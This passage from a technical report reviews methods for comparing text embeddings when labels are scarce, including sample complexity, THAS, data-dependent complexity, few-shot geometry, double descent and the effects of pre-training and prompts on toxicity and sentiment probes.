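| 461 | Sample complexity | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
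| 474,838 | Log loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Code length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | SDL | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Whitney and colleagues write that the best embedding changes with dataset size under both older measures here too, but this is true only of code length, where it changes from layer 0 to layer 1. Under log loss, layer 1 is best at both sizes, although it leads layer 0 by only 0.01 at 461 labels, and layers 0 and 2 swap ranks between the two sizes.

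### Why mutual information cannot rank embeddings

Mutual information does not depend on the size of the dataset either, but a ranking based on it would always put the raw text first or equal first. This is because, by the data processing inequality, no embedding can contain more information about a label than the text it came from.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the argument further. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between embeddings and labels. On this definition the experimenter should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates the information. They then assume that no two sentences produce the same BERT embeddings. If so, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from its embeddings, and applying the inequality in both directions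 gives

I(Y; text) ≥ I(Y; embeddings) ≥ I(Y; text recovered from embeddings) = I(Y; text)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. BERT's embeddings therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of any other model that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the embeddings. They recommend studying "ease of extraction" instead, but admit that they have no definition of it.

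Their assumption about unique embeddings has since gained support. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard left-to-right transformers, different texts almost surely have different last-token vectors, both before and after training. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. Using the vectors for every token at one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. The proof does not cover BERT or mean pooling, though two averaged vectors are also very unlikely to be identical. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe on these vectors fails, the cause is not missing information.

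None of this helps moderators who have a hundred labels. Whitney and colleagues compare the situation to intercepting a coded message, which contains the enemy's plan but may be impossible to read in practice. Similarly, a tiny difference between two vectors can identify the text each came from without helping a linear probe tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

Pimentel and colleagues set out to measure only information, but ease of learning still affected their results. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's embeddings cannot contain less information than fastText's, but they were estimated to contain less in six languages. In Turkish, the difference was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. They attribute this to the limited training data.

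A year later Pimentel and Cotterell proposed measuring how much a probe with n labels improves on a predictor that uses only the class frequencies in those labels. With few examples of English grammatical relations, probes on BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT did worse than this baseline and so scored below zero, while probes on fastText did better than the baseline. Like the other low-label measures in this report, this one measures how much a learner can extract from an embedding with limited data, so the data processing inequality does not force equal scores.

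### What a target costs

Fixing a target removes the dependence on n but introduces a dependence on the target, ε. When two curves cross, the choice of target can change which representation wins. In the MNIST table, the CIFAR network wins at a target of 0.1, but the VAE wins at 0.75 because only the VAE reaches it within 60 labels. In the parity example, the noisy copy wins at a target of 0.5 bits and the raw bits win at 0.1 bits.

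Where the learning curve is nearly flat, a small change in the target greatly changes the number of labels needed. Whitney and colleagues allow targets in accuracy as well as log loss. Buckmann and Hill's probes reached a mean accuracy of 0.80 with 100 labels and 0.83 with 400, so raising an accuracy target from 0.80 to 0.83 would quadruple the labels needed. Sampling noise that shifts a measured score by one point could likewise move the estimated sample complexity by a hundred labels or more.

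The target also has to be achievable. Some loss may remain even with unlimited labels, for example because readers disagree about toxicity, and a target below that loss makes both measures infinite. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss as the target. That works for MNIST, but for a new forum it would require the large labelled collection that the moderators lack, and a linear probe might never match the large model.

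Whitney and colleagues first define SDL with the lowest possible loss as its baseline, and call this version bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell dispute this, and for ordinary probes they appear to be right. In the standard large-sample approximation, a probe with k weights has an excess loss of about k/(2n) nats after n labels. The sum of these losses grows like (k/2) ln n, without limit. For a probe on BERT with 769 weights, every tenfold increase in data would add about 885 nats. The sum stays finite in the parity example because the probe has only d bits to learn, after which its loss is exactly zero. It also stays finite in the version with a chosen ε if the target is slightly above the lowest achievable loss, because the sum then stops after a finite number of labels.

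Donoway and colleagues object to the same version because, in practice, the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. Their measure, excess description length, avoids this problem and needs no target. However, it cannot replace SDL for ranking embeddings, because it can be close to zero both when the probe learns nothing and when it learns everything almost immediately.

Both target-based measures assume that the loss never rises as labels are added, which is not always true. They also depend on the chosen probe, as the parity example shows. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several probes, and *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) does this for image embeddings. Its method trains simple and complex probes side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well, so the preferred probe can change as data accumulate.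 However, the paper summarises the result as a code length, which still depends on the size of the dataset.

The main difficulty for low-annotation probing is that many curves end before they reach a useful target. On ELMo, the best layer needed about 238,000 labelled words to reach a loss of 0.1. A study with budgets of 100 to 1,000 would accurately report "more than 1,000" for all three layers, which gives no basis for choosing between them. A looser target would separate the layers, but choosing it after seeing the curves is as arbitrary as choosing a budget that way.

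A fixed target suits a team that can buy more labels and has to meet a specification. If a filter must be 90% accurate before it goes live, the team needs to know whether that will take 500 labels or 5,000. Choosing the embedding with the lower sample complexity then saves a measurable amount of money. A fixed target also suits benchmarks intended for use with datasets of different sizes.

If the number of labels is fixed, performance at that number is the better measure, as Whitney and colleagues accept. The moderators of the new forum in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni have a fixed number of labels and must choose an embedding even if none of the candidates is very good. The study's ALC suits that situation reasonably well because it involves no target.

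## Why some embeddings need fewer labels than others

With a hundred labels, the forum's embedding A gave 82% accuracy and embedding B gave 66%. The main explanation for such gaps in the probing literature is that few labels suffice when texts with nearby embeddings tend to share a label. A hundred labelled comments leave most of the embedding space empty, so the probe has to classify almost every new comment using labelled ones some distance away. One or two labels per region may be enough if the toxic comments lie in a few regions that contain little else, but if they are scattered among the harmless ones, each label is little help in classifying the comments around it.

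### Measuring whether neighbours share a label

In their 2023 study, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the task hierarchical alignment score (THAS). Computing it takes four steps:

1. Embed a large set of labelled texts and cluster them without looking at the labels. Every text starts as its own cluster. Ward's method then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters, until only one cluster remains.
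2. At each level of this hierarchy, give every text a score equal to the share of toxic texts in its cluster.
3. Rank the texts by score and compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that get flagged.
4. Average the areas over all levels, from one cluster to n clusters.

Suppose two one-dimensional embeddings, A and B, each place the same six comments, three of them toxic, at 0, 1, 3, 10, 11.5 and 14. In A, the toxic comments are at 0, 1 and 3. In B, they are at 0, 3 and 11.5, alternating with the harmless ones.

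| Clusters | Latest merger | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 with 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 10 with 11.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 with the pair at 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14 with the pair at 10 and 11.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1 | everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| THAS | | 0.92 | 0.73 |

With two clusters, B has two toxic comments out of three on the left and one out of three on the right. Flagging the left cluster catches two thirds of the toxic comments with a precision of 2/3, and flagging everything also catches the remaining third, with a precision of 1/2. The area is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.61. A moderator who labels one random comment in each cluster and copies its label to the others gets all six right in A, but 3.3 on average in B.

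The clusters are identical in A and B, so a measure of cluster quality that ignores labels gives both embeddings the same score. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues used one such measure for comparison, the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the width of clusters with the distance between them. Lower values mean tighter, better separated clusters. They averaged the index over all levels, as they did for THAS.

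### The 2023 test

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues studied five embeddings on four datasets. For each of the 20 combinations, they computed the ALC over 100 to 1,000 labels, the THAS and the averaged Davies-Bouldin index. Each cell in the table below gives the ALC, then the THAS, except in the last column, which gives the Davies-Bouldin index averaged over the datasets.

| Embedding | IMDb | Wiki Toxic | Civil Comments | Sentiment140 | Index |
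|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, mean pooling | .84 / .84 | .50 / .67 | .32 / .27 | .79 / .75 | 3.11 |
| GloVe | .80 / .80 | .48 / .63 | .26 / .26 | .74 / .73 | 2.31 |
| BERT, CLS token | .80 / .80 | .48 / .56 | .23 / .22 | .74 / .74 | 2.96 |
| fastText | .75 / .77 | .41 / .57 | .18 / .21 | .66 / .71 | 2.33 |
| Bag of words | .76 / .71 | .32 / .50 | .11 / .20 | .59 / .68 | 3.76 |

Over the 20 combinations, the study reports a Pearson correlation with ALC of 0.98 for THAS and 0.11 for the Davies-Bouldin index. Recalculating from the printed scores gives 0.95 and −0.10, differences too large to be due to rounding, but THAS still correlates far more strongly with ALC. The study concludes that alignment with the task, rather than the shape of the clusters alone, explains performance with few labels.

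The figure of 0.98 overstates the evidence because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. About 93% of the variance in ALC in the table lies between datasets. All five embeddings score high on IMDb and low on Civil Comments, partly because IMDb is scored by accuracy and Civil Comments by F1 with 8% positives. The area under the precision-recall curve also falls when positives are rare. The share of positives in each dataset (50%, 9%, 8% and 50%) correlates with ALC at 0.90 over the same 20 points, although it contains no information about the embeddings.

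A fairer test compares embeddings within one dataset. The table gives correlations between ALC and THAS of 0.85 on IMDb, 0.85 on Wiki Toxic, 0.93 on Civil Comments and 0.99 on Sentiment140. Each is based on five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, but four high values are hard to attribute to chance. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues also averaged both measures over the datasets, which removes the differences in difficulty, and the correlation across the five resulting points was again 0.98.

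THAS is less reliable for small differences in ALC. On IMDb, the bag of words has a slightly higher ALC than fastText but a clearly lower THAS. On Wiki Toxic, GloVe and BERT's CLS token tie on ALC, but their THAS differs by 0.07. The Davies-Bouldin index does slightly better within datasets than on the pooled data, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.52 (negative is expected, since lower index values mean better clusters). This is mostly because the bag of words has the worst clusters and the worst curves. Among the other four embeddings, mean-pooled BERT has the worst clusters on every dataset but the best curves.

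THAS cannot replace a learning curve. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues computed it on samples of 10,000 labelled texts, ten times the largest number of labels on the curve. They say it is not a method for choosing an embedding, because anyone with that many labels can cross-validate a classifier. They suggest holding the embedding fixed and using THAS to compare labellings, for instance to see whether coarse or fine topic categories fit the embedding better.

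THAS is also close to being a classifier score, since it measures how well cluster membership predicts labels. Its agreement with ALC therefore supports only the narrow claim that embeddings with pure neighbourhoods also suit a linear probe. A linear probe can work without pure neighbourhoods, because clustering follows the directions in which the embeddings vary most, while a probe with enough labels can find a direction that separates the classes even if the embeddings vary little along it.

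Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, use the labels to form clusters instead. They merge two groups only if both have the same label and the merged region does not overlap a region with another label. If this leaves one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the classes. For part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags, the method produced 17 clusters for the base version of BERT and 1,487 for the large version of RoBERTa. The method tests whether a linear rule exists, but Zhou and Srikumar note that a task is not easy just because such a rule exists.

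### Strong and weak patterns in the embeddings

Whether the probe can find the right direction from few labels depends on how much the embeddings vary along it. Yauney and Mimno (2021), in *Comparing Text Representations*, measure this with data-dependent complexity (DDC), which Arora and colleagues had derived in 2019 for very wide two-layer neural networks. The experimenter scales every embedding to length 1 and computes a similarity between each pair of texts:

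H_ij = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

The labels form a vector y of +1s and −1s, and

DDC = √( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n )

For example, if the embeddings of two comments have a cosine similarity of 0.9, H has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.385 elsewhere. The DDC is then 1.5 if the comments share a label and 4.2 if their labels differ. DDC penalizes nearby texts with different labels, much as THAS does.

For a larger dataset, the eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … of H give a clearer picture. Each one is a pattern across the texts, such as long comments against short ones, and its eigenvalue μₖ measures how strongly the pattern shows in the similarities. The formula then becomes

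DDC² = (2/n) Σ (qₖ·y)² / μₖ

Labels that follow the strong patterns give a low DDC, and labels that follow weak ones give a high DDC.

A linear probe behaves similarly. With squared loss and an L2 penalty λ, it fits only a fraction μₖ/(μₖ + λ) of the part of the labels that follows pattern k, where μₖ is here the pattern's eigenvalue in the matrix of plain dot products between embeddings. The probe therefore learns strong patterns first, and weaker ones become usable as labelled texts are added, because the eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to the number of texts. On this account, the start of a learning curve depends on how much of the label follows the strongest patterns, and the later rise depends on how much follows the weaker ones.

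Raw DDC values from different embeddings are not comparable. Yauney and Mimno found this on MNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. A bag of words had a DDC of 2.8 and pre-trained RoBERTa-large embeddings had 15.9, yet a classifier reached 67.1% accuracy with the RoBERTa embeddings and was close to guessing with the bag of words. In the RoBERTa embeddings, 100 eigenvectors account for 98.4% of the variance. The remaining eigenvalues are tiny, and dividing by them gives almost any labelling a high DDC.

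Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the real labels with hundreds or thousands of random labellings of the same texts. For the bag of words, nearly 30% of random labellings had a lower DDC than the real one. For BERT, the DDC of the real labels was 80% of the random average, and none of the sampled random labellings had a lower DDC. They also express the gap in standard deviations, and for BERT it was 71. The ratio is a better guide to how much easier the real labels are, because with 20,000 texts, random labellings all have nearly the same DDC, so even a modest gap spans many standard deviations.

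The comparison also works with one embedding and several labellings. Yauney and Mimno represented posts from two internet forums as bags of words and labelled them by forum, by year, and by whether the author posted in the morning or the afternoon. When the forums were about bicycles and computer science theory, the DDC of the forum labelling was 375 standard deviations below the average for random labellings. For two computer science forums, it was 98 standard deviations below. The morning-or-afternoon labelling had a higher DDC than every random labelling.

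Like THAS, DDC requires thousands of labels, which limits its practical use. Two texts can also have a large effect on it. In one MNLI sample, a pair with identical word counts and opposite labels raised the DDC from about 3.0 to 4.2. Yauney and Mimno did not test unbalanced classes, so its usefulness for toxicity is unknown.

### Distance, spread and dimension

THAS and DDC summarise a whole dataset. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) instead uses a few properties of the classes to predict the error rate for each number of labelled examples. It treats each class as a cloud of points around a centre. Its classifier averages m labelled examples of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. This rule is linear, like logistic regression, but simpler.

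The predicted error on a class is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ½ [ s + (r − 1)/m ] / √( 1/(Dm) + b/m + a )

All the quantities are relative to the spread of the class in question:

- s is the squared distance between the two centres.
- r is the squared spread of the other class, so r = 1 if the classes are equally wide.
- D is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the class varies appreciably.
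- a and b measure how much this class and the other class vary along the line between the centres.

Greater distance helps at every m, but the advantage of high dimension fades as m grows. A new comment and the average of a few labelled comments from its class each deviate randomly from the true centre. In a few dimensions, the two deviations often point in opposite directions by chance, which puts the comment far from its own class's average and can make it look closer to the wrong class. In many dimensions, the deviations are almost perpendicular, so this rarely happens. More examples also shrink this error, so dimension then matters less.

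The term a is not divided by m. It comes from variation among the new comments, so adding training examples does not reduce it. The predicted accuracies below are for two invented embeddings with s = 0.2 and r = 1. Embedding A has D = 200 and a = b = 0.008, and embedding B has D = 50 and a = b = 0.004.

| Examples per class | 1 | 5 | 50 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | 75% | 83% | 86% | 87% |
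| Embedding B | 72% | 86% | 93% | 94% |

A's curve starts higher because of its dimension, and B's ends higher because its classes vary less along the line between their centres. Under the theory, curves can therefore cross even when the distance between centres is fixed. The term 1/(Dm) equals a when m = 1/(Da), which is 5 examples for B and less than one for A. In a student project, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida simulated this transition with synthetic clouds. The formula worked well for small m but overstated the error for large m.

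The term (r − 1)/m matters only when there are few examples. The classifier then makes more mistakes on the wider class. In one of Sorscher and colleagues' image tasks, a classifier trained on a single photo of each of two flowers was 87% accurate on one flower and 44% accurate on the other.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 new categories using ResNet-50, an image network trained on 1,000 others. Average accuracy on pairs of new categories was 92.0% with one example per category and 98.6% with five, and the predicted errors matched the measured ones closely. The formula also worked for recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A later study of images, *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024), found that distance between centres explained differences in accuracy between brain regions, while dimension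 explained the differences between most layers of artificial networks.

None of these tests used text, and the fit may be looser on the forum comments. Photos of one animal may form a single cloud, but insults, threats and slurs probably form several, and the average of several clouds may lie where there are no comments. THAS handles this case better because it allows a class to occupy many clusters. The short formula also omits a noise term for classes that vary in the same directions. Toxic and harmless comments share topics and slang, so that term could be about as large as 1/(Dm).

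The formula underestimates a logistic probe's accuracy at the end of the curve, where there are many labels. The averaging classifier always places its boundary at right angles to the line between the class averages. With enough labels, logistic regression can learn to tilt the boundary away from directions in which both classes vary. Sorscher and colleagues found that other classifiers did no better than averaging when examples were few, so the formula is more useful for the start of a probe's curve.

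Adding dimensions helps when it divides the same variation among more directions. Extra coordinates of pure noise also increase D, but they widen the clouds, which shrinks s. *When predict can also explain*, a 2024 paper on choosing models of neural data, works out this special case and finds that error rises steadily with the noise in the irrelevant dimensions.

### The peak near n = d

A linear model without a penalty can get worse with more data as the number of labeled examples approaches d, the number of coordinates in the embedding. For BERT, d is 768, so budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels start below d and end above it.

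This is clearest in least-squares regression. When n is well below d, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the usual choice is the smallest. When n is close to d, there is almost no choice left, so the model has to fit every error in the training data exactly. This often requires very large weights, because the training points barely vary in some directions. When n is well above d, an exact fit is impossible and the errors average out.

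Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, plot the effect for 500 dimensions. Their data vary equally in all directions, the true weight vector has length 1, and the noise in y has a variance σ² of 0.25. Changing d to 768 in the same set-up gives these expected squared errors on new data:

| Training examples | 100 | 400 | 700 | 800 | 1,000 |
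|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.16 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 6.44 | 1.08 |
| Best L2 penalty | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Always predicting zero would give 1.25. Without a penalty, training on 1,000 examples gives worse results than training on 400, and training on 800 is far worse than using none. With the best penalty, every increase in data improves the results.

The penalty limits the error that noise adds in directions where the training data barely varies. Let γᵢ² be the sum of squares of the training data along direction i. Without a penalty, noise adds σ²/γᵢ² to the error in that direction, which is 25 when γᵢ² is 0.01. With a penalty λ, it adds σ²γᵢ²/(γᵢ² + λ)², which is practically zero at the best λ here, 192. However, the penalty also shrinks the useful part of the weights, most of all in directions where γᵢ² is small.

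Nakkiran and colleagues prove that in this set-up the expected error never rises with n if λ has its best value, dσ² divided by the squared length of the true weight vector. This is because adding an example never lowers any γᵢ, and the error falls as the γᵢ grow. The result also holds for any larger λ, so an experimenter who is unsure of the best value should err towards a strong penalty.

The proof assumes squared loss and data that vary equally in all directions, and neither condition holds for a logistic probe on BERT. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture, with support from numerical checks, that the result still holds for Gaussian data that vary unequally. They also construct a case with unusual data and uneven noise in which the error rises even with the best penalty. A tuned penalty therefore protects strongly against a peak but does not rule one out.

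Logistic regression also has its error peak at a different point, where a flat boundary can no longer separate the training labels perfectly. This happens at about n = 2d for random labels, or roughly 1,540 labels for BERT, and later for labels that depend on the embedding. An unpenalised logistic curve that stops at 1,000 labels may therefore not have reached its error peak.

### How often real curves misbehave

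*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, published in 2022, noted that many practitioners dismissed such effects as artificial and that nobody had shown whether this was true. The LCDB 1.1 database has since provided evidence. Yan and colleagues trained 28 classifiers on up to 265 tabular datasets, with 25 repetitions at each training-set size. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point or that gains did not taper off. The table shows the results for three linear classifiers on data that was not rescaled.

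| Classifier | Ill-behaved | With a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Ridge classifier (least squares with an L2 penalty) | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 24.5% |

Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to unpenalised least squares, and its peaks occurred where n roughly equalled d, as the theory predicts. The 5.3% figure for logistic regression may overstate the problem. Yan and colleagues used a 5% significance level and warn that up to 5% of curves could be false alarms, so the figure is barely distinguishable from zero.

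The ridge classifier provides indirect evidence about the penalty. When Yan and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, the ridge classifier's share of ill-behaved curves fell from 17.0% to 4.2%, while the share for discriminant analysis stayed at 37.7%. This is probably because shrinking large features makes a fixed penalty relatively stronger, and discriminant analysis has no penalty. Standardising the features, which leaves them larger, did not help the ridge classifier.

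Yan and colleagues used default settings for all their classifiers and leave tuning to future work. Low-annotation probing tunes the penalty strength λ by cross-validation at every budget, so its curves should be ill-behaved less often than theirs. If a published curve on BERT embeddings dips between 700 and 900 labels, a weak penalty is the first thing to check.

### Embeddings with thousands of dimensions

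Embeddings from larger language models have more coordinates. Those from Llama 2 7B have 4,096, so every point on a learning curve from 100 to 1,000 labels has fewer labels than coordinates. The probe can therefore fit any training labels perfectly at every budget, and the peak in test error for a least-squares probe would lie far to the right of the plot.

The penalty also matters less in this range. In Nakkiran and colleagues' set-up with 4,096 dimensions, the expected error at 1,000 examples is 1.09 without a penalty and 1.06 with the best one. At 100 examples, both errors are 1.23. Buckmann and Hill likewise found that the penalty hardly affected their probes on Llama 2 with 10 or 100 labels.

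But the same calculation predicts that the probe should learn almost nothing, since an error of 1.06 is not much better than the 1.25 from predicting zero. Buckmann and Hill's probes, however, reached 80% accuracy with 100 labels, so real embeddings must differ from the set-up in an important way. The difference may be the uneven eigenvalues that Yauney and Mimno found, which mean that a few strong patterns account for most of the variation. If the label depends mainly on these patterns, the probe has far fewer than 4,096 things to learn.

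This is why the number of coordinates is a poor guide to the number of labels needed. Sorscher and colleagues estimate the effect of keeping only M randomly chosen coordinates of a very large representation:

SNR(M) = SNR(all) / √(1 + D/M)

If the classes have an effective dimension D of 50, 768 coordinates retain 97% of the signal-to-noise ratio and 4,096 retain 99%. Extra coordinates of the same kind add little once the number of coordinates, M, is well above D, but they need not do harm. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for random projections of evenly spread data and with the best penalty, a model with more coordinates is never worse on average than one with fewer.

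Comparing BERT with a larger model requires a tuned regularization penalty. Otherwise, BERT's probe may perform worse as the number of labels approaches BERT's smaller embedding dimension, while the larger model's probe does not. The gap at 700 or 800 labels would then partly reflect the difference in dimension. Stopping both curves at 500 labels would reduce the problem but discard half the range.

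## What the method has found in language models

In May 2025, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni studied the forum moderators' choice between a general-purpose model and one trained on the forum's own posts. Most other findings come from researchers who drew similar learning curves for other purposes, usually on larger models.

### General or specialised pre-training text

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni compared standard BERT, pre-trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, with BERT pre-trained from random weights on a specialised corpus alone and with standard BERT further pre-trained on that corpus. They used seven specialised corpora, from 56,000 words of short questions (TREC) to 100 million words of online comments (Civil Comments). They then measured the ALC on nine tasks. Seven came from the same datasets as the corpora, and the other two were to sort toxic comments by type.

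Each specialised corpus consisted of a dataset's own texts, without the labels or the test set. Pre-training therefore included the comments used to train the probe, but not those used to test it. A forum could likewise pre-train a model on all its posts, labelled or not. But this is close to a best case, because hardly any other corpus could resemble the task so closely.

The table gives ALCs, as percentages, for the last layer with mean pooling. Brackets show the number of epochs, or passes through the specialised corpus. The two sentiment tasks use accuracy and the two toxicity tasks use F1.

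| Task | Specialised corpus | Specialised only | General only | General, then specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 18M words | 61.6 (20), 61.7 (40), 84.1 (80) | 81.4 | 86.7 (20), 87.1 (40) |
| Sentiment140 | 21M words | 70.2 (10), 71.9 (20) | 71.8 | 76.7 (10), 77.5 (20) |
| Wiki Toxic | 11M words | 50.0 (20), 50.5 (40) | 50.1 | 54.6 (20), 54.7 (40) |
| Civil Comments | 100M words | 18.8 (10), 18.4 (20) | 23.6 | 26.0 (10), 25.9 (20) |

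On the first three tasks, a model trained only on the specialised corpus did as well as standard BERT or slightly better. The IMDb model was trained on about 1.4 billion words over 80 epochs, counting repeats, which is roughly 1% of what standard BERT was trained on. Training on both kinds of text gave the best result on all four tasks, with gains of 2 to 6 points over standard BERT. The gain on Sentiment140 is the least certain because its test set has only 498 tweets.

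The IMDb row also shows how much the result depends on when pre-training stops. After 40 epochs the specialised model was 12 points above guessing, and the last 20 of those epochs had added almost nothing. By 80 epochs it had gained another 22 points. An experimenter who stopped at 40 would have concluded that 18 million words were far too few. The specialised models for the other three tasks were trained for at most 40 epochs, so they might also have improved with more training.

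Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni name TREC, which has a tiny corpus, as the exception to the good results from specialised text. Civil Comments looks like another exception, even though its specialised corpus is the largest. The model trained on that corpus alone scored 5 points below standard BERT, on a task where random guessing scores about 14.

The results on Wiki Toxic also depend on pooling. With the CLS token from the second-to-last layer, the specialised model scored 56.4 after 40 epochs and standard BERT scored 46.6. With the best of the eight combinations of layer and pooling for each model, the specialised model scored 56.4, standard BERT 52.6 and the model trained on both kinds of text 55.7. Because these combinations were chosen using the test scores, the specialised model's lead of 0.7 over the combined model means little, but its lead of 3.8 over standard BERT is harder to dismiss.

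### When the corpus and the task do not match

A forum with few posts of its own might borrow text from another site for further pre-training. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni tested this by trying every corpus on every task. Further pre-training on a mismatched corpus sometimes improved BERT's embeddings and sometimes made them worse.

They then asked whether similarity between the corpus and the task's texts could predict the outcome. One of their measures is n-gram coverage, the share of the task's distinct words and short phrases that also occur in the corpus:

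coverage = |N_t ∩ N_c| / |N_t|

where N_t is the set of n-grams in the task's texts and N_c is the set in the corpus. The other measure compares frequencies:

similarity = 1 − Σ P_t(n) × |P_t(n) − P_c(n)|

where P_t(n) and P_c(n) are the relative frequencies of n-gram n in the task and in the corpus. For the models with both kinds of pre-training, the Spearman rank correlation between coverage and the change in ALC was 0.74 over all tasks and 0.76 over the two-class tasks. For the frequency measure it was 0.57 and 0.80.

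These correlations are useful because a team can calculate both measures before labelling anything, but it is unclear what the measures capture. Coverage tends to rise with the size of the corpus, so Civil Comments will cover more of almost any task than TREC does. The frequency measure depends almost entirely on very common words, so it mostly compares style. A word that makes up 5% of the task's text and 3% of the corpus lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, while a topical word with frequencies of 0.1% and 0.01% lowers it by about a thousandth as much. The correlations may also be due in large part to the matched pairs, where similarity is high and the gains were largest, and the paper gives no separate figure for the mismatched ones.

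### Why standard BERT's scores changed between papers

Standard BERT's areas are lower in this study than in the group's 2023 and 2024 papers, but not on every task. For the second-to-last layer with mean pooling, the drop is 0.09 on Civil Comments, 0.06 on Sentiment140 and 0.03 on IMDb, with no drop on Wiki Toxic. A different divisor in the formula for the area would have changed all four areas by the same proportion, so it cannot fully explain the drops.

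The texts themselves may differ. The 2025 paper describes removing markup and unusual characters from the toxicity datasets and gives shorter average lengths than the 2024 study, such as 14 instead of 23 for a tweet. That could reflect different cleaning or a different way of counting. The task-alignment score for Civil Comments changed much more, from 0.27 to about 0.73, so the group must have changed how it calculates that score. The paper does not discuss these differences. They do not affect comparisons between the three kinds of pre-training, because all the models in the 2025 study went through the same procedure.

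### Does a relevant prompt improve the embedding?

Adding an instruction to each comment takes far less compute than pre-training. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (October 2025), Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested whether instructions that fit the task give better embeddings. They wrote five templates for each of four kinds of task: toxicity, sentiment, topic, and inference between two sentences. One toxicity template puts "Check for toxicity:" before the comment. They also tested five templates of random words and the unchanged text, making 26 versions in total. They applied these to eight datasets, embedded the results with BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and trained L2-regularised linear probes.

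The table shows F1 on Wiki Toxic, using the last layer and mean pooling.

| Model | No prompt | Random words | Toxicity | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa | 61.2 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-2 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

Toxicity prompts helped BERT, but sentiment prompts helped it just as much. Random words worked best for RoBERTa, and every prompt hurt GPT-2. Results on the other datasets were no more consistent. On IMDb, sentiment prompts raised BERT's accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3% and lowered RoBERTa's from 90.7% to 90.5%. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but with tens of thousands of test texts, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

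Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also tested how prompts affect the scores. They embedded the instruction and the comment separately and averaged the two vectors. For a given prompt, this shifts every comment's embedding by the same amount, which the probe's constant b can offset. At each layer tested, the scores for all prompts were within 0.03 points of each other. The changes in the table must therefore arise when the model processes the prompt and comment together.

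The paper draws no learning curves and does not state a label budget, but its scores suggest that the budget was large. BERT without a prompt has an F1 of 0.607 on Wiki Toxic, which is close to the 0.61 that the group's 2024 study obtained with all the training labels and well above the 0.50 averaged over 100 to 1,000 labels. The paper therefore complements the low-annotation studies, and its negative result may not apply to a forum with only a hundred labels.

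### Prompts when labels are scarce

Other evidence suggests that the label budget matters a great deal here. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* includes two linear probes on frozen RoBERTa-large. One reads the last layer for the plain text. The other adds a short sentence with a blank, such as "It was ___", and reads the vector at the blank, where the model would predict a word like "great" or "terrible". The table gives average accuracy over eleven datasets, or ten at 2,048 labels.

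| Training labels | 64 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 77.3 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| With prompt | 86.5 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Difference | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

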